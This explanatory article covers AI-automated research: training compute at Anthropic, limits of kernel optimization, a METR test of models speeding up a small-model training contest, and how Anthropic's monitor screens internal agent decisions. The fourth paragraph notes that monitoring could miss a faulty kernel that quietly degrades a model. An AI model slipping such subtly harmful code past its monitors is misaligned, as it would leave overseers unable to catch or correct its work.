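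Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish also stresses that compute remains important to AI research and development. A faster kernel lets a developer do more with its chips but barely changes the number of operations in a training run, so regulators who count only operations would miss the gain.

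Gains from kernel optimization seem less likely to compound than gains from research in general. Once a kernel reads data as fast as the memory allows, nobody can make it faster without changing the chip or the calculation. The benefit to the server shrinks even before that point. If attention takes half the server's time, a tenfold speedup of attention makes the server 1.82 times as fast, and a second tenfold speedup adds only another 9%. New chips and model designs keep creating slow code for agents to improve, but much of that work only recovers performance the hardware could already deliver in theory.

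METR's study of spending, as The Decoder describes it, shows that small gains add up but become hard to find. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps, a 33-fold speedup that averages about 4% per step. METR then let six models work on the already optimised program, with up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models achieved nothing beyond measurement noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contestants spent roughly $2,500 worth of their time for each 1%. The M890 run, by contrast, started with code that perhaps nobody had tuned for the chip.

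People may also find it hard to check so much automated work. Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion decisions by its internal agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Infobae. Reviewing those roughly 21,000 blocked decisions at five minutes each would take one person about 1,800 hours, nearly a full working year. Such monitoring could miss a faulty kernel, because it looks like ordinary code and may only make a model's answers slightly worse. Better automatic tests would reduce the problem, but someone still has to decide what they should cover.

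Even at Anthropic, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to METR findings that McCandlish describes in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish adds that METR thinks the pace could still increase. For Alibaba, the 33 training cycles are a more direct test than the kernel. If the company published the model's score and the chip time used after each cycle, outsiders could see whether the later cycles gained as much as the first few for the same compute.
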